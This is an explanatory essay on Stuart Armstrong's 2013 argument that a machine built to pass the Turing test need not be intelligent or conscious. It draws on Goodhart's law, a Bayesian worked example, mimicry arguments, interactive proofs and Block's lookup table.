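# Stuart Armstrong's partial p-zombies: why passing a Turing test need not show understanding

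## The post and what it claims

The Turing test is meant to assess whether a machine is intelligent. A judge converses by text with a machine and a human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. On 17 May 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the test in a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *The flawed Turing test* (2013) he says he would bet that the first entity to pass "will not be conscious, or intelligent, or have whatever spark or quality" people want the test to detect. His reason is that its makers will have built it to pass. The post drew 184 comments, and some of the clearest statements of Armstrong's view are in his many replies.

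### Background

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit in another room and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Typing hides voices and looks, and the interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The respondent takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing was already considering a machine built to play the game, since he remarks later in the paper that a machine programmed for it would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

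Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He gave these figures only as part of his forecast, not as a pass mark, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the length of the questioning and the success rate as adjustable.

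The zombies in Armstrong's title come from the philosophy of mind. A p-zombie, or philosophical zombie, is an imagined being physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience. It behaves exactly as the person would, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, some zombies would even spend their time discussing consciousness. Philosophers use the idea to argue against materialism, also known as physicalism, which holds that the physical facts settle all the mental ones. Saul Kripke asked whether God, having created the whole physical universe, had to do anything more to provide for consciousness. Materialists answer no, so most of them hold that a p-zombie is impossible, because an exact copy of a person's body would also have the person's mind.

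Armstrong says in his opening paragraph that he is a materialist and rejects p-zombies. He also rejects epiphenomenalism, which *Zombies! Zombies?*, a LessWrong essay on the subject, defines as the belief that consciousness exists but has no effect on the physical world. On that view, people would write the same books and have the same arguments about materialism even if nobody had ever felt anything. Armstrong includes the disclaimer because a reader who hears that a machine could talk like a person and lack consciousness may well suspect the speaker of believing in p-zombies or epiphenomenalism.

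Armstrong's argument starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is the same idea applied to social indicators. The more weight decision-makers put on an indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process they wanted to monitor. Armstrong quotes Campbell's version, gives "Goodhart's law" as another name for it, and adds that it applies well beyond social indicators.

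### From the school inspector to the super-chatterbot

He illustrates it with a school inspector who has to judge the all-round education of some 14-year-olds. The students contrast the Montagnards with the Girondins, answer quickly on prime numbers, and play passable pieces from *Die Zauberflöte*. The inspector then learns that the principal expected these questions, because the inspector rarely varies them, and that the school has taught nothing but 18th-century France, number theory and Mozart operas for three years. The students really do know about the French Revolution, but the inspector can no longer infer from those three subjects how well they know the others.

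Armstrong then imagines that nobody has heard of the Turing test and that someone builds a machine to track rats across a city. An examiner talks with the machine, and it unexpectedly passes the test. He would conclude that it was very likely conscious or intelligent, since nobody had designed it to pass. But nearly everyone has heard of the Turing test, so he expects the first machines that pass to be dedicated systems designed entirely for that purpose. There was some precedent for this in 2013. The Loebner Prize was an annual competition for conversational programs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records wide agreement that entrants designed their programs solely to win its minor prize for the year's best competitor.

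A commenter, Said Achmiz, thought Armstrong had mistaken Turing's purpose. Turing called the question of whether machines think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and on Achmiz's reading he meant to replace it, so it makes no sense to ask how well the test detects thinking. Armstrong replied that a replacement must still be closely related to the original question, and that if Turing had proposed winning a quiz show instead, everyone would now agree he had chosen badly. He compared the test to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose scores he takes to be closely related to intelligence in people who have not trained for it. I think Armstrong is right here, at least against anyone who cites a pass as evidence of a mind.

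Armstrong's quiz show example draws on Watson, the question-answering computer that IBM built for *Jeopardy!*. Watson had beaten the best human players, and Armstrong says that it did so without showing any other skill of a truly intelligent being. In the comments he admits that the result shocked him. He had believed that some problems were "AI-complete", meaning that only a true AI could solve them and that a machine able to solve one could solve them all, and he had thought of linguistic ability as the queen of human skills. In *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, a post from September 2013, he adds that AI scientists of earlier decades would have concluded that winning took general intelligence, or competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Watson is a precedent for succeeding at a language task without general intelligence, but it does not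 follow that machines will manage open conversation in the same way. In the thread, Armstrong asks only that people keep that possibility open.

Armstrong thinks that, with enough data and statistical algorithms, people could plausibly create beings that are "nearly perfectly conscious from a (textual) linguistic perspective". He calls them super-chatterbots. A judge could identify one only with long and tedious effort, even though it is good only at chatting. In his one concrete example, someone asks a super-chatterbot for a plan and gets one that sounds good but fails, because the machine has parroted other people's plans with minimal changes.

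One commenter said some human programmers are like this, talking intelligently about programming but surprisingly bad at building anything that works. Another objected that people often repeat their teacher's words too, so a machine that did so might really be as intelligent as a relatively stupid person. Armstrong answered that when the student and the machine perform equally well, the student has more skill and the machine has more data. He left open whether enough data could produce general intelligence, or something close to it, but noted that achievements of this kind had so far generalised less than people might have expected.

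Armstrong still thinks a machine that passed would be "rather nifty", and he would grow more confident in its intelligence as the test became longer and more complicated and the exchanges more intricate. In the comments he suggests that a test of six months or more might be enough, even for a machine built to pass by crunching data. He never says how long a test he has in mind for the opening bet, which makes the bet hard to settle, because the first machine to pass a five-minute test could be very different from the first to pass a six-month one.

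Armstrong proposes creating more varied analogues of the Turing test and keeping them secret. Machine-learning developers already test systems on examples they weren't trained on, since a system can do very well on material it has memorised. Armstrong wants judges to take a similar approach by changing the conditions, adding requirements, measuring something else and being unfair. Commenters disputed whether a judge who may ask anything needs the tests to be secret.

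### What makes the zombie partial

The phrase "partial p-zombies" appears only in the title. In the text, Armstrong calls super-chatterbots "the closest plausible analogues to p-zombies", and his position is consistent only because the analogy is loose. A true p-zombie matches a conscious person in every physical respect, so no examination could tell the two apart. A super-chatterbot has a computer instead of a brain and cannot do most of what the person can, so a judge who tried out one of its plans would find the difference.

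Someone can reject p-zombies without defining consciousness by behaviour, contrary to an objection from a commenter called Shmi. Rejecting p-zombies means denying that two physically identical beings could differ in experience, and a chatterbot and a person are not physically identical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicalists accept that a being could duplicate human behaviour and still lack the felt qualities of experience. They would have to accept less than that for Armstrong's machine, which duplicates only what a person would type.

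The idea has a precursor in Descartes, who thought that two failings would expose a machine made to look and behave like a human being. It could not use language creatively or act appropriately in arbitrarily varied situations. A super-chatterbot has overcome only the first of these failings.

### Understanding, intelligence and consciousness

Armstrong's bet covers consciousness, intelligence and "whatever spark or quality" the test might reveal, and his title adds understanding. These are different properties. Consciousness is having experiences. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings. Understanding is harder to define, because some philosophers tie it to experience and others to performance. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) defines it by performance, so that a model understands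 a task if it does the task as well as a human expert. By that standard, a super-chatterbot would understand conversation but not planning, whether or not it felt anything. Conversely, a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language.

Armstrong uses the word "understanding" only in his title, and he comes closest to discussing it in his remark about parroting plans. Turing had considered the same worry. He compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

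Most of the post is about intelligence. The inspector wants to know how broad an education is, Watson lacks the other skills of an intelligent being, the super-chatterbot cannot plan, and the secret tests are meant to be ones that "a genuine intelligence would deal with". Consciousness comes up in the bet, in the verdict on the rat-tracker and in the comparison with p-zombies, but none of the examples gives evidence about consciousness separately from intelligence. Nobody thinks the drilled students feel nothing, and a machine's bad planning is little evidence either way about whether it has experiences.

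When Shmi complained that Armstrong had not defined "conscious", Armstrong frankly replied that a definition was "a high bar to cross". TheOtherDave, another commenter, asked what "conscious from a linguistic perspective" meant. Armstrong explained that nobody could distinguish such a machine from a conscious being through linguistic interaction alone, so the phrase describes only how the machine appears. TheOtherDave accepted this but argued that the mental work behind such conversation would be so closely correlated with every other sign of consciousness that any procedure for ruling out the machine would also rule out conscious beings. The post does not answer this objection. Armstrong gives reasons to think that a machine could converse well without planning well, but he gives none to think that it could converse well without having experiences.

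Four days later he restated his claim in *General intelligence test*. He would not take the Turing test as definitive evidence of general intelligence if the agent had been "specifically optimised on the test". He left out consciousness and the prediction, and now treated general intelligence as a matter of degree, marked by not performing stupidly in a novel environment. The new claim is much easier to defend than the bet, because a machine could be generally intelligent even if passing the test did not prove it. In the original thread Armstrong had even allowed that a machine might need general intelligence to pass for an ordinary human.

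Armstrong's claim is much narrower than the one the philosopher John Searle drew from his Chinese room thought experiment, published in 1980. Searle imagined himself alone in a room, following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters he could not read, and sending out answers good enough to convince people outside that someone in the room knew Chinese. He concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him, that if he does not understand Chinese by running the program, no other digital computer does "solely on that basis". That applies to every program, whatever its makers built it for. Armstrong doubts only what passing a Turing test shows when the machine was built to pass. In *AI prediction case study 3*, written with Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, he finds Searle's argument unconvincing to anyone who does not share Searle's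 intuitions. The two would also disagree about a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Searle denies that even a neuron-by-neuron simulation would understand Chinese, while Armstrong says he would count the emulation as conscious if it passed a Turing test.

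## Why building a machine for the test weakens what a pass shows

Armstrong would trust a rat-tracker that passed the Turing test and doubt a machine built to pass it, even if both had typed exactly the same words. This is consistent because the strength of evidence depends partly on how often it would turn up if the hypothesis were false. A pass is strong evidence of general intelligence only if machines without general intelligence would rarely pass.

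Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of intelligence after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of intelligent machines ÷ pass rate of unintelligent machines)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Building a machine for the test changes the answer mainly by raising the bottom number.

### A worked example

Armstrong gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 machines are generally intelligent, and that 90 per cent of the intelligent ones would pass a Turing test. Then 900 of the 1,000 intelligent machines would pass.

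If the makers had all been working on something else, as with the rat-tracker, very few of the other 99,000 machines would pass. If 0.1 per cent did, 99 unintelligent machines would pass alongside the 900 intelligent ones, and a judge could be about 90 per cent confident that a machine that passed was intelligent. If the makers were all aiming at the test, far more of the unintelligent machines might pass. If 30 per cent did, that would be 29,700 machines; the likelihood ratio would fall from 900 to 3, and the judge's confidence should be only about 3 per cent.

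A ratio of 3 is still evidence, since it triples the odds. This fits Armstrong's modest claim, in the comments on *The flawed Turing test*, that he "would want more proof" when the makers had optimised the machine for the test. His secret tests could provide that proof. Suppose the judge gives a second, unannounced test, which 90 per cent of intelligent machines and 1 per cent of unintelligent ones would pass. Of the machines that passed the first test, 810 intelligent and 297 unintelligent ones also pass the second, and the judge's confidence that a passing machine is intelligent rises from 3 per cent to about 73 per cent.

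This assumes that the two results are independent given the hypothesis, so that an unintelligent machine that passed the first test is no more likely than any other unintelligent machine to pass the second. That assumption is probably false if smooth talk helps a machine pass both tests. If 10 per cent of the unintelligent machines that passed the first test also passed the second, the judge would end up only about 21 per cent confident that the machine was intelligent. The second test therefore has to be different in kind. Armstrong suggests, among other things, disconnecting the machine from the internet, perhaps still letting it watch some popular television at human speed, waiting for society to change, and then asking it about concepts that did not exist when it was disconnected.

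The 30 per cent figure is the most open to dispute. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect more false passes when developers aim at the test, because they will keep any trick that gets past the judges, whether or not it helps with anything else, but it provides no estimate of how many more. If passing for an ordinary human requires general intelligence, as Armstrong allows it may, a pass would show that the machine had it, whatever its makers intended.

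The result also depends on the 1 per cent starting probability of intelligence, which the example uses for both kinds of machine. People trying to build a good conversationalist may be more likely to end up with a general intelligence than people trying to track rats. If 25 per cent of the test-built machines were intelligent, a machine that passed would be as likely to be intelligent as not. Armstrong's bet that the first machine to pass will not be intelligent therefore depends on both a low starting probability and a high rate of false passes.

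### Emulations, exam scores and bats

Armstrong compares two machines that both pass the test. One is a whole brain emulation, a computer model copied from a particular person's brain, and the other is a new system designed to pass by "mass data crunching". He would call the emulation conscious even without a definition of consciousness, because anyone who accepts that humans are conscious must accept that an accurate copy of a human is too. He wants more proof before saying the same of the second machine.

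The emulation's makers were trying to copy a brain, and Armstrong finds it hard to conceive of a very flawed copy that could still pass. A pass is therefore evidence that the copying worked, and the case for consciousness rests on the emulation's likeness to a human being. The data-cruncher has no such likeness, so any inference that it is conscious has to rest on the conversation alone.

I find this persuasive as long as the makers were aiming at accuracy. If they had kept adjusting a faulty emulation until it talked convincingly, they would have been optimising for the test. Said Achmiz also doubted that a copy's flaws would be noticeable. He thought Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* made a "somewhat convincing case" that an emulation could pass something like a Turing test without consciousness or human-level general intelligence.

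Armstrong's SAT analogy works in the same way, since training takes a student out of the group in which scores correlate with intelligence. MugaSofer, another commenter, pointed out that this intelligence is itself what an IQ test measures, and guessed that IQ tests also become less predictive when people train for them. If so, finding and publishing one better test cannot solve the problem.

In March 2014, Armstrong applied the idea to experience in *Other minds and bats*. Thomas Nagel had argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, however much they learn about bat brains. Armstrong imagines a "vampire" who claims to know what it is like to be both a bat and a human. Asking the vampire for a description won't test this claim, because the vampire might have the knowledge but be unable to put it into human terms. Transplanting the vampire's brain into a bat's body and watching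 how it behaves might show only that the vampire knows how bats act.

Armstrong asks how the vampire acquired the knowledge. If the vampire is an expert on bat behaviour who also likes sonar and paragliding, flying well in a bat's body is weak evidence that it knows what it is like to be a bat. If it has instead spent years studying how bat brains function, but has never seen a living bat or even a documentary or photograph of one, behaving correctly would be strong evidence. Armstrong's rule is that the vampire likely knows what it is like to be a bat if that is the most likely explanation of what the observers see.

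The second vampire's history rules out copying from observation, but it may not rule out other ways to pass without understanding. Someone who knew enough about the circuits controlling a bat's wings might work out how bats move without any idea of how flying feels. Failing the test would not prove much either. One commenter had learned over three or four weekends to hear the shapes of nearby objects from echoes, and so arguably knew part of what a bat's life is like, but did not expect to pass the vampire test.

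Another commenter had met a woman who said she could visualise four dimensions, and asked her how many corners a tesseract (the four-dimensional version of a cube) has. The commenter noted that a correct answer would have given very little information, presumably because anyone can memorise the number sixteen. The woman seemed to try to count the corners and lost track, which the commenter found more convincing.

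### Objections from the comment thread

The commenter Bugmaster rejected the whole approach: "What matters is how an agent acts, not what powers its actions." He would take an object that behaves in every way like a one-kilogram rock to be a rock. It could be an alien spaceship in disguise, but he would want a good reason to believe that. He suspected that people who demand more than behaviour from a machine are relying on some form of dualism, the view that minds are more than physical.

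Armstrong's argument relies on behaviour throughout and doesn't need dualism. He told Bugmaster that if a chatterbot turned out to be great at playing music without anyone having programmed that in by hand, he would count it as strong evidence of general intelligence. But he denies that a judge can tell from a sample of conversation how the machine will behave elsewhere. Knowing that somebody built the machine to do well on that sample is the sort of good reason Bugmaster asks for in the case of the rock.

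Bugmaster had a better objection. The judge may not know where the machine came from, so he asked how anyone could tell a brain emulation from a bot designed to mimic one. Armstrong replied, "By knowing its provenance," meaning how it came to be. He added that people might eventually learn to tell by reading its code. He compared this to judging whether someone is lying, which is easier if you know whether they have been professionally trained to lie.

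That doesn't help a judge who has only the conversation to go on, but who can still allow for the uncertainty. Suppose the machine in the worked example is equally likely to come from either group. The average rate of false passes is then about 15 per cent, and a pass leaves the judge roughly 6 per cent confident, compared with 3 per cent for test-built machines and 90 per cent for the others. A judge who cannot rule out that the machine was built for the test should therefore be almost as cautious as one who knows it was.

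Achmiz also argued that if "can machines think?" is meaningless, then so is asking whether the Turing test shows that machines can think. He read Turing as predicting that once machines talked well enough, people would start treating them as thinkers and the philosophical dispute would end. Armstrong answered that Turing's paper was more than "an exercise in applied sociology" and that Turing was in effect proposing a definition of thinking. Achmiz accepted that the test could serve as a working definition, but said it was of little use to anyone who had a different property in mind, such as consciousness.

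Achmiz may be right about Turing, and his point about consciousness is fair, but it weakens the argument about general intelligence much less. It is meaningful to ask whether a machine that talks well can also make plans that work, and people can check the answer.

TheOtherDave asked why deliberate design should matter. A programmer might never think about the test and just use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better performers from each generation and varies them. If that process selected machines for success in certain environments, he argued, their success there would be just as poor a guide to general intelligence. The same goes for humans, who fail all kinds of cognitive tests because their ancestors never faced anything similar. He asked at what point we should conclude that humans are not generally intelligent either, only optimised for particular tests.

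He is right that intention doesn't matter, and the calculation doesn't include it. But how much selection should make us doubt a success depends on how well the candidate could do in the selecting environment without the ability in question, and on how far its skills reach beyond that environment. People can learn calculus and chess, though natural selection never rewarded either. Elsewhere in the thread, Armstrong said that most humans have a certain level of general intelligence, and that groups of humans with tools and time have much more. He did not think anything could be intelligent in every possible environment, so on his view the failures TheOtherDave mentions would not count against humans.

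Consciousness is different because people don't normally infer it from test results. When someone in the thread asked why anyone should attribute emotions to other people, Richard_Kennaway answered that the questioner has emotions and other people seem to be the same sort of thing. That reasoning applies to humans regardless of how they evolved, and it also supports Armstrong's verdict on the emulation.

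### Mimicry and gaming

Philosophers have since made arguments of the same form specifically about consciousness. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) starts from mimicry in biology. Predators avoid monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and viceroy butterflies have evolved to look like monarchs. The monarch's wing pattern indicates poison, but the best explanation of the viceroy's pattern is how predators react to it, so the pattern alone is no reason to think the viceroy is toxic.

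Schwitzgebel and Pober define a "consciousness mimic" as something that has observable features suggesting consciousness because those features resemble another being's, and an audience takes them as signs of consciousness in that being. A toy that plays "hello" when a child switches it on is a simple case. They argue that an important range of AI systems are mimics, and that nobody can infer consciousness in these systems from behaviour that would indicate it in a human. Armstrong's machine, built to pass the test, fits the definition well, with humans as the beings it imitates and the judge as the audience.

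Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should presume that aliens whose behaviour was as sophisticated as ours were conscious, because otherwise our own consciousness would be inexplicable luck. They don't apply this presumption to mimics. They treat an entity's history as evidence, and take no position on whether it also helps to determine which things have minds. Two machines alike in every respect relevant to consciousness would either both be conscious or both lack consciousness, but someone who sees only their behaviour may reasonably trust one more than the other.

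A speaker who learns by copying can still understand the words rather than merely mimic them. Children learn to talk by imitation, but a child normally repeats a new word for an object because they have grasped what the word refers to.

The mimicry argument only blocks the inference from imitating a feature to having it, and Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a mimic may have the feature it imitates. If the audience is demanding enough, the mimic might even need that feature to pass. For example, the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one, which supports Armstrong's preference for longer tests. The argument also leaves open whether memory and linguistic understanding would bring experience with them.

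Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a closely related difficulty, the "gaming problem", in their *Aeon* essay *What Has Feelings?*, also available on York University's news site, YFile (2023). Gaming happens, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, when a system that feels nothing uses human-generated data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient, or able to feel.

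In one of their examples, which doesn't involve language, researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. The robot registers pressure and produces a programmed expression modelled on a typical human response. This expression is no evidence that the robot is in pain, though the same expression would be good evidence of pain in a person.

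Like Armstrong, Andrews and Birch make an exception for brain emulations. If researchers emulated an animal's brain neuron by neuron, and the emulation showed the same signs that had convinced them the animal felt pain, they should take seriously the possibility that the emulation feels pain too. Octopuses and crabs don't raise the worry that their behavior only imitates ours, because they have no human data to copy and nobody engineered them to perform like people.

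They go further than Armstrong and claim that a sign open to gaming "loses its evidential value". For that to be true, unfeeling systems would have to show the sign exactly as often as feeling ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. This is plausible for the robot's face, where we know the whole mechanism. It is harder to establish for a complicated system, so Armstrong's view that the evidence weakens by degrees seems safer.

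Andrews and Birch also propose a different remedy from Armstrong's. He proposes more varied tests, which makes sense for intelligence, because the more unfamiliar things a machine can do, the more generally intelligent it is. Andrews and Birch think a system might be able to game any behavioural sign of sentience, so they want to look at the computations inside it. They admit that no current theory specifies which computations to look for, because the theories rest on evidence from humans and cannot separate what is essential to consciousness from what merely accompanies it in us. They hope that studying animals in which sentience evolved independently will help.

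### If performance is understanding

On a functional view of understanding, much of this worry about why a machine was built is misplaced. If expert-level performance is enough for understanding, as *Do Zombies Understand?* defines it, then the best chess programs understand chess, even though programmers built them to win. It also wouldn't matter if a chatterbot's makers had designed it only to pass the Turing test, as long as it could converse as well as an expert.

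In the paper, Ariel Goldstein and Gabriel Stanovsky also offer a stricter definition, which requires the model to be conscious as well, and they do not claim that either definition is the one true meaning of "understanding". In his title, Armstrong denies that the super-chatterbot understands, but he does not choose between the two definitions. Someone who holds the functional view can reject his denial as far as conversation is concerned.

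Even on the functional view, how a machine was built matters when a judge has to decide whether it is as good as an expert. Goldstein and Stanovsky avoid the problem by imagining a chatbot, Z, that excels on every possible language test. They argue that if Z were exploiting accidental patterns in its data, it would fail on examples that lacked those patterns, which contradicts the assumption that it excels on every test. But a real judge sees a limited number of answers, and a machine built for the test may have been prepared for just those questions.

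## Whether free questioning already exposes a machine that can only talk

The judge in a Turing test may ask anything, so the machine's makers can't prepare it for particular questions, as a school can drill its students when it knows roughly what an inspector will ask. One commenter on *The flawed Turing test* based the strongest objection in the thread on this point.

The commenter thinks Turing wanted a test that would satisfy both people who believe machines can think and people sure they can't. An ordinary exam would satisfy neither side. If the machine did well, the sceptics would say its programmers had hired experts in the subject and built "a brittle facade of apparent knowledge". If it did badly, its supporters would say the exam was too hard and a human would have done no better. Turing's test has no syllabus, because the judge can ask anything, and no pass mark, because a human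 takes the same test at the same time. Supporters of a weak machine can then protect it only by keeping the test short. That won't persuade the sceptics, who can say that a machine that passed a five-minute test would have run out of prepared replies in the sixth minute.

### Three questions

The commenter calls this stock an "opening book", the chess term for memorised opening moves, and suggests three questions that would force a machine to go beyond it. Which is heavier, my big toe or a 747? Which is heavier, a symphony or a sonnet? And which of those two questions is better for catching a computer?

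With a lot of engineering, a program could identify objects and estimate their weights, which would let it answer the questions about the toe and the plane. Programmers could also write code to spot trick questions about the weight of things that have none. But the right answer to the third question depends on the other two, so a machine that only stores replies needs a separate reply for every possible pair of those questions.

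Suppose the opening book covers 1,000 questions. The machine needs 1,000 answers for questions that stand alone, but about a million (1,000 × 1,000) for a question that compares two earlier ones, and a billion for one that refers back to three. Each additional earlier question multiplies the number by 1,000. The commenter estimated that this rapid growth would begin about 40 seconds into an interview that could last all day.

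The judge can also repeat the opening questions after half an hour. A human might well ask, "Didn't you ask that earlier?" A program that keeps no record of the conversation won't detect the repetition, and one that keeps a growing record may get slower.

VCM, another commenter, replied that the designer can also think of a decisive question, or read it on the judge's blog, and add the answer. That works for any one question, but the judge can invent new linking questions far more easily than the designer can store answers to all of them. A bigger weakness is that the judge can make mistakes. The commenter's own story about a day-long test ends with a tired interrogator mistaking the human for the machine for the fourth time that week.

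### Watson and interactive proofs

Armstrong cited Watson as a precedent for a machine with great verbal skill and no general intelligence. SilasBarta pointed out that nobody could adapt the later *Jeopardy!* questions to Watson's answers to make it fail. A judge who can do that will move towards a machine's weak points, so the machine has to be strong everywhere. SilasBarta thought adaptive questions would have exponentially increased what Watson had to learn, but admitted that humans wouldn't have done any better against them.

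Armstrong meant only that people can train a computer specifically for the test in at least some areas, not that Watson could pass a Turing test or come close. SilasBarta answered that this worry applies only to restricted versions of the test, such as one where the "conversation" is just a game of chess, which a machine can already pass. SilasBarta was right that Watson's success is little evidence of how a machine would handle adaptive questioning, but that doesn't rule out a machine that handles every kind of conversation well and does badly at everything else.

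The commenter who began this exchange also said there are mathematical proofs that a machine can't pass this kind of test, except with exponentially small probability, unless it contains an efficient algorithm for the whole range of problems. SilasBarta referred to the theorem that IP equals PSPACE, which concerns interactive proofs.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may be lying. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend tells you that two balls that look identical to you are different colours. You hide the balls, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you swapped them. A friend who can't tell them apart will guess right about half the time, and has about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. If your friend is right 20 times in a row, you can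 be almost certain that the balls differ, even though they still look identical to you.

IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check in this way. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that it is the same as PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Unpredictable questions are essential to this, because a prover that could foresee every question could write out the whole exchange beforehand, and the verifier would do no better than by reading a written proof. The theorem therefore somewhat supports the idea that free questioning is much more powerful than a fixed exam.

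But the verifier in the theorem learns only that a claim is true, not how the prover knows it. Since the prover has unlimited power, it might have stored every answer, so passing doesn't prove that a machine contains an efficient algorithm. Interactive proofs also need an exact definition of a correct answer, and nobody has an exact definition of a sensible remark about sonnets.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed the comparison in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). To deal with stored answers, he assumed that the machine doesn't need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the test. Under that assumption, he argued, a pass is strong evidence of intelligence.

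### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that breaks this assumption. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth, and so on.

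This lookup table would pass an hour-long test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a chess player called Jones, whose brilliant play is no evidence of his own brilliance because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

Block considers the objection that the table would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's test uses 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to converse sensibly. That reply doesn't help Armstrong, because his bet is about machines that people will actually build.

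Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more detailed estimate. He limits the judge to 500 characters per turn, mostly made up of the 10,000 most common words, and still gets about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, units far smaller than an atom, so the table for a single turn wouldn't fit. For an hour of about 50 exchanges, McDermott puts the total at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Fifty turns at his own rate would make it 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but neither table could exist.)

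Programmers can shrink the table with tricks. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name, a program with a slot for names can use one branch instead of one for every possible name. McDermott thinks tricks like this don't reduce the table's total size by much. To shrink it enough, someone would have to do serious AI research to work out how people represent knowledge, interpret sentences and move between topics.

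McDermott also denies that a full table would have to be unintelligent. If people wrote all the replies in advance, he argues, the judge is talking to them with a delay, and the table isn't a legitimate contestant. But a compiler could, in principle, also produce the table. Compilers often rewrite a program into a longer form that behaves identically and runs faster, and one could expand a program that models a person's mind into a table covering one hour of conversation. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the program would stop being intelligent.

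That argument is not decisive, since many small changes can add up to a big one, but it does show that "it only looks things up" is not enough reason to deny that something is intelligent. Other philosophers have also attacked Block's conclusion. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, identifies a brain's cognitive properties with the way its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever the wiring in between. According to *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, his machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

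Armstrong thought a lookup table "might well be intelligent" if it had general skills, such as making long-term plans that worked. TheOtherDave said instead that if he became convinced he had been talking to a lookup table, he would be much less confident that he could learn about any system by conversing with it.

### What the numbers leave open

The counting argument rules out a machine that stores its replies, but not a compact program that computes them. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to 20 digits to add. Nobody could store all the answers, but a few lines of code can produce any of them, and nobody would call that code generally intelligent. Similarly, a program that could judge how well a question would catch a computer could answer the third question about any pair, including new ones.

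Armstrong had this kind of machine in mind when he wrote of big data and statistical algorithms. In his follow-up post on 21 May 2013, he suggested that the data already on the internet, combined with fairly cunning algorithms, might be enough for a machine to converse as well as a human. McDermott could accept that such a program was possible and add that its makers must have solved hard problems about language. Armstrong doubts whether their solutions would be any use outside language.

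The evidence available in 2013 favoured the objectors. One commenter had tried to write stories with Google by searching for "Fred was bored and", choosing the next word from the results and repeating the process. The text rarely stayed coherent for much longer than the search string. VCM noted that in similar problems, such as speech recognition, programs get very good but then reach a limit somewhere above 90 per cent that is hard to pass without more data. Armstrong conceded that this might preserve the Turing test as a test of general intelligence.

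He also thought that the web had made it easier for a program to get through open-ended questioning, because the program can now draw on a huge amount of writing about almost anything. To counter this, DSimon suggested that the judge search for a question's key phrases before asking it. If the results could be combined into a coherent answer, the judge should add details to the question until they can't.

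Free questioning can also test abilities other than chatting. When a commenter asked whether it would be cheating to set the machine a few toy problems in ordinary language, Armstrong replied, "Definitely. Hence do it!", and added that the problems would have to be new each time. ThrustVectoring doubted that there were many new maths problems easy enough for ordinary people to solve, but planning problems are easier to invent. A judge could describe six guests who dislike one another, ask for a seating plan and check the answer on paper. A machine that parrots other people's plans should fail, so the judge can expose Armstrong's own example, a super-chatterbot, through conversation alone, at least in simple cases. It is much harder to check by text whether a long-term plan would work in practice, or whether a machine can do what it describes.

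### Taking the test outside conversation

In the follow-up post, Armstrong wrote that the space of possible conversations might not be as vast as it looks, especially for a machine with some simple ways of classifying them. He proposed that, instead of holding a conversation, testers should choose from the much larger space of real-world problems without announcing their choice.

Besides months-long tests and isolation from the internet, Armstrong proposed that the judge break the agreed rules. The judge might abandon text and give the machine time to download voice software, extend the deadline without asking, offer bets with real money, or insist on a video about a particular theme. His simplest proposal is to have a chatterbot do calculus, a musical program chat, and a calculus program make music. When Bugmaster asked about a machine good at both chatting and music, Armstrong said he would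 test it on three-dimensional movement.

These tests may ask too much. Viliam_Bur imagined a mute person, picked at random from the street, who has to download voice software and talk to the judge without arousing suspicion, which many humans would fail to do.

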